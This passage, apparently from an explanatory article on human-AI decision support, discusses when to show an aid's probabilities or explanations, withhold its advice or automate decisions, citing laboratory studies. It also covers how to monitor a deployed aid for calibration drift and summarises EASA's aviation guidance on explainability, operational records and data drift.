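| Show categories | Everyone faces the same few thresholds, and the boundaries match them |
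| Withhold the advice | Operators do better without it at that level |
| Automate | The aid alone costs less than an operator using it, counting errors and time |

Withholding advice keeps some correct recommendations from the operator, because the aid is often right even when the operator is better on average. In the 2023 experiment, participants who didn't see the recommendation did better than those shown both estimates when the recommendation was wrong, and worse when it was right. The break-even rule for icing advice applies here too. If withholding gains 15 points of accuracy when the aid is wrong and loses 6 when it is right, it improves overall accuracy only when the aid's chance of being right is below 15/21, or 71%. Asking operators to answer before they see the advice is a milder option, and it had the best result in that experiment, though participants found it more complex than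 simply seeing the AI's confidence.

A probability is sometimes the wrong thing to show. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared forms of support on visual puzzles and on logic questions from a law school admission test, with 20 people in each group. They chose items so that the AI was right 60% of the time, and did not manipulate calibration or resolution.

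| What people saw | Accuracy on visual puzzles | Accuracy on logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | Between 53.5% and 60.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Answer and the AI's written explanation | Between 53.5% and 60.5% | 72.5% |

The forms of support did not differ significantly on the visual puzzles. On the logic questions, explanations were clearly best, and probabilities were no better than the answer alone. A written argument can help someone check a logical conclusion, so people may have used the explanations to find the right answer themselves.

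The comparison may understate how useful probabilities are, though. The questions were selected to include many of the AI's mistakes, but this didn't lower its confidence in those answers, so the displayed probabilities were probably too high.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate decisions on the visual puzzles would have been if the AI had decided whenever its top probability was well above the next highest, and people who saw the probabilities had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people decided everything. This was calculated afterwards from the same responses, so it needs testing on new cases. In practice, a case can be automated only if the operator doesn't need to look at it for another reason, as a radiologist might when the AI has ruled out only one disease.

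Laboratory results can guide these choices but can't replace a trial with the people who will use the aid. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 papers on trust calibration and found none that reported a field study.

### Checking for drift

An aid that was calibrated at launch may not stay calibrated. The workshop might start repairing a new make of machine, or the camera lens might get scratched. Operators are unlikely to notice such changes quickly. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, by Marusich, Files and colleagues, reviews evidence that people's trust can lag well behind changes in a system. People also adjust their trust less as they gain experience with a system whose reliability stays constant, so experienced operators could be slow to react when its reliability does change.

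The designer can monitor the aid's record instead. Suppose the workshop investigates whenever 83 or fewer of the last 100 parts marked 90% turned out to fit. If the aid is still right 90% of the time, each batch of 100 has about a 2% chance of causing a false alarm. If its accuracy has fallen to 80%, the chance of detecting the drop is about 81% per batch. A workshop that sees one such part a day would need more than three months to collect a batch, so a rarely used confidence level may be wrong for a long time before anyone can tell.

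The record also has to include parts with high probabilities. If technicians measure only the parts with low probabilities and nobody logs returns, the workshop will never learn how often the high probabilities were wrong. Measuring a random sample of the high-probability parts would fix this.

When performance drops, the designer needs to know whether calibration or resolution has changed. If the workshop's old figures still separate good recommendations from bad ones but are all too high, recalibration will fix them. If the lens is so scratched that parts marked 95% and parts marked 60% are almost equally likely to fit, only a new lens or another source of evidence will help. Recalibration can confuse experienced operators. A technician who has learned that 75% means 35% will be too sceptical when the display starts showing accurate figures, so someone should tell her about the change.

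### What the European aviation regulator asks for

Aviation has some of the most detailed official guidance on machine learning. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on the subject, which covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", and intends to base later rules on them.

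The paper considers existing rules for cockpit design sufficient for a system that only improves what a pilot can see, such as a better traffic display. A system that supports decisions, for example by suggesting the best airport to divert to, also needs what EASA calls operational explainability, meaning understandable information about how it reached its result. The paper lists five attributes for this information: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. The information might include a stated probability, but a pilot who sees "85%" still doesn't know how the system chose the airport.

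The guidance on records is closer to the tests described above. Applicants should provide a way to record the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour, including its interactions with the operator. EASA expects the records to be good enough to detect individual deviations from expected behaviour and track their trends over longer periods. One of its examples is checking whether the inputs in service have drifted from those the designers assumed. This check doesn't require outcomes, so it can give an earlier warning than a calibration test, but it can't show whether the stated probabilities are still accurate.

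In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies a similar principle to AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. EASA also suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment.

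EASA is developing more formal requirements. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act, and in June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of the concept paper.
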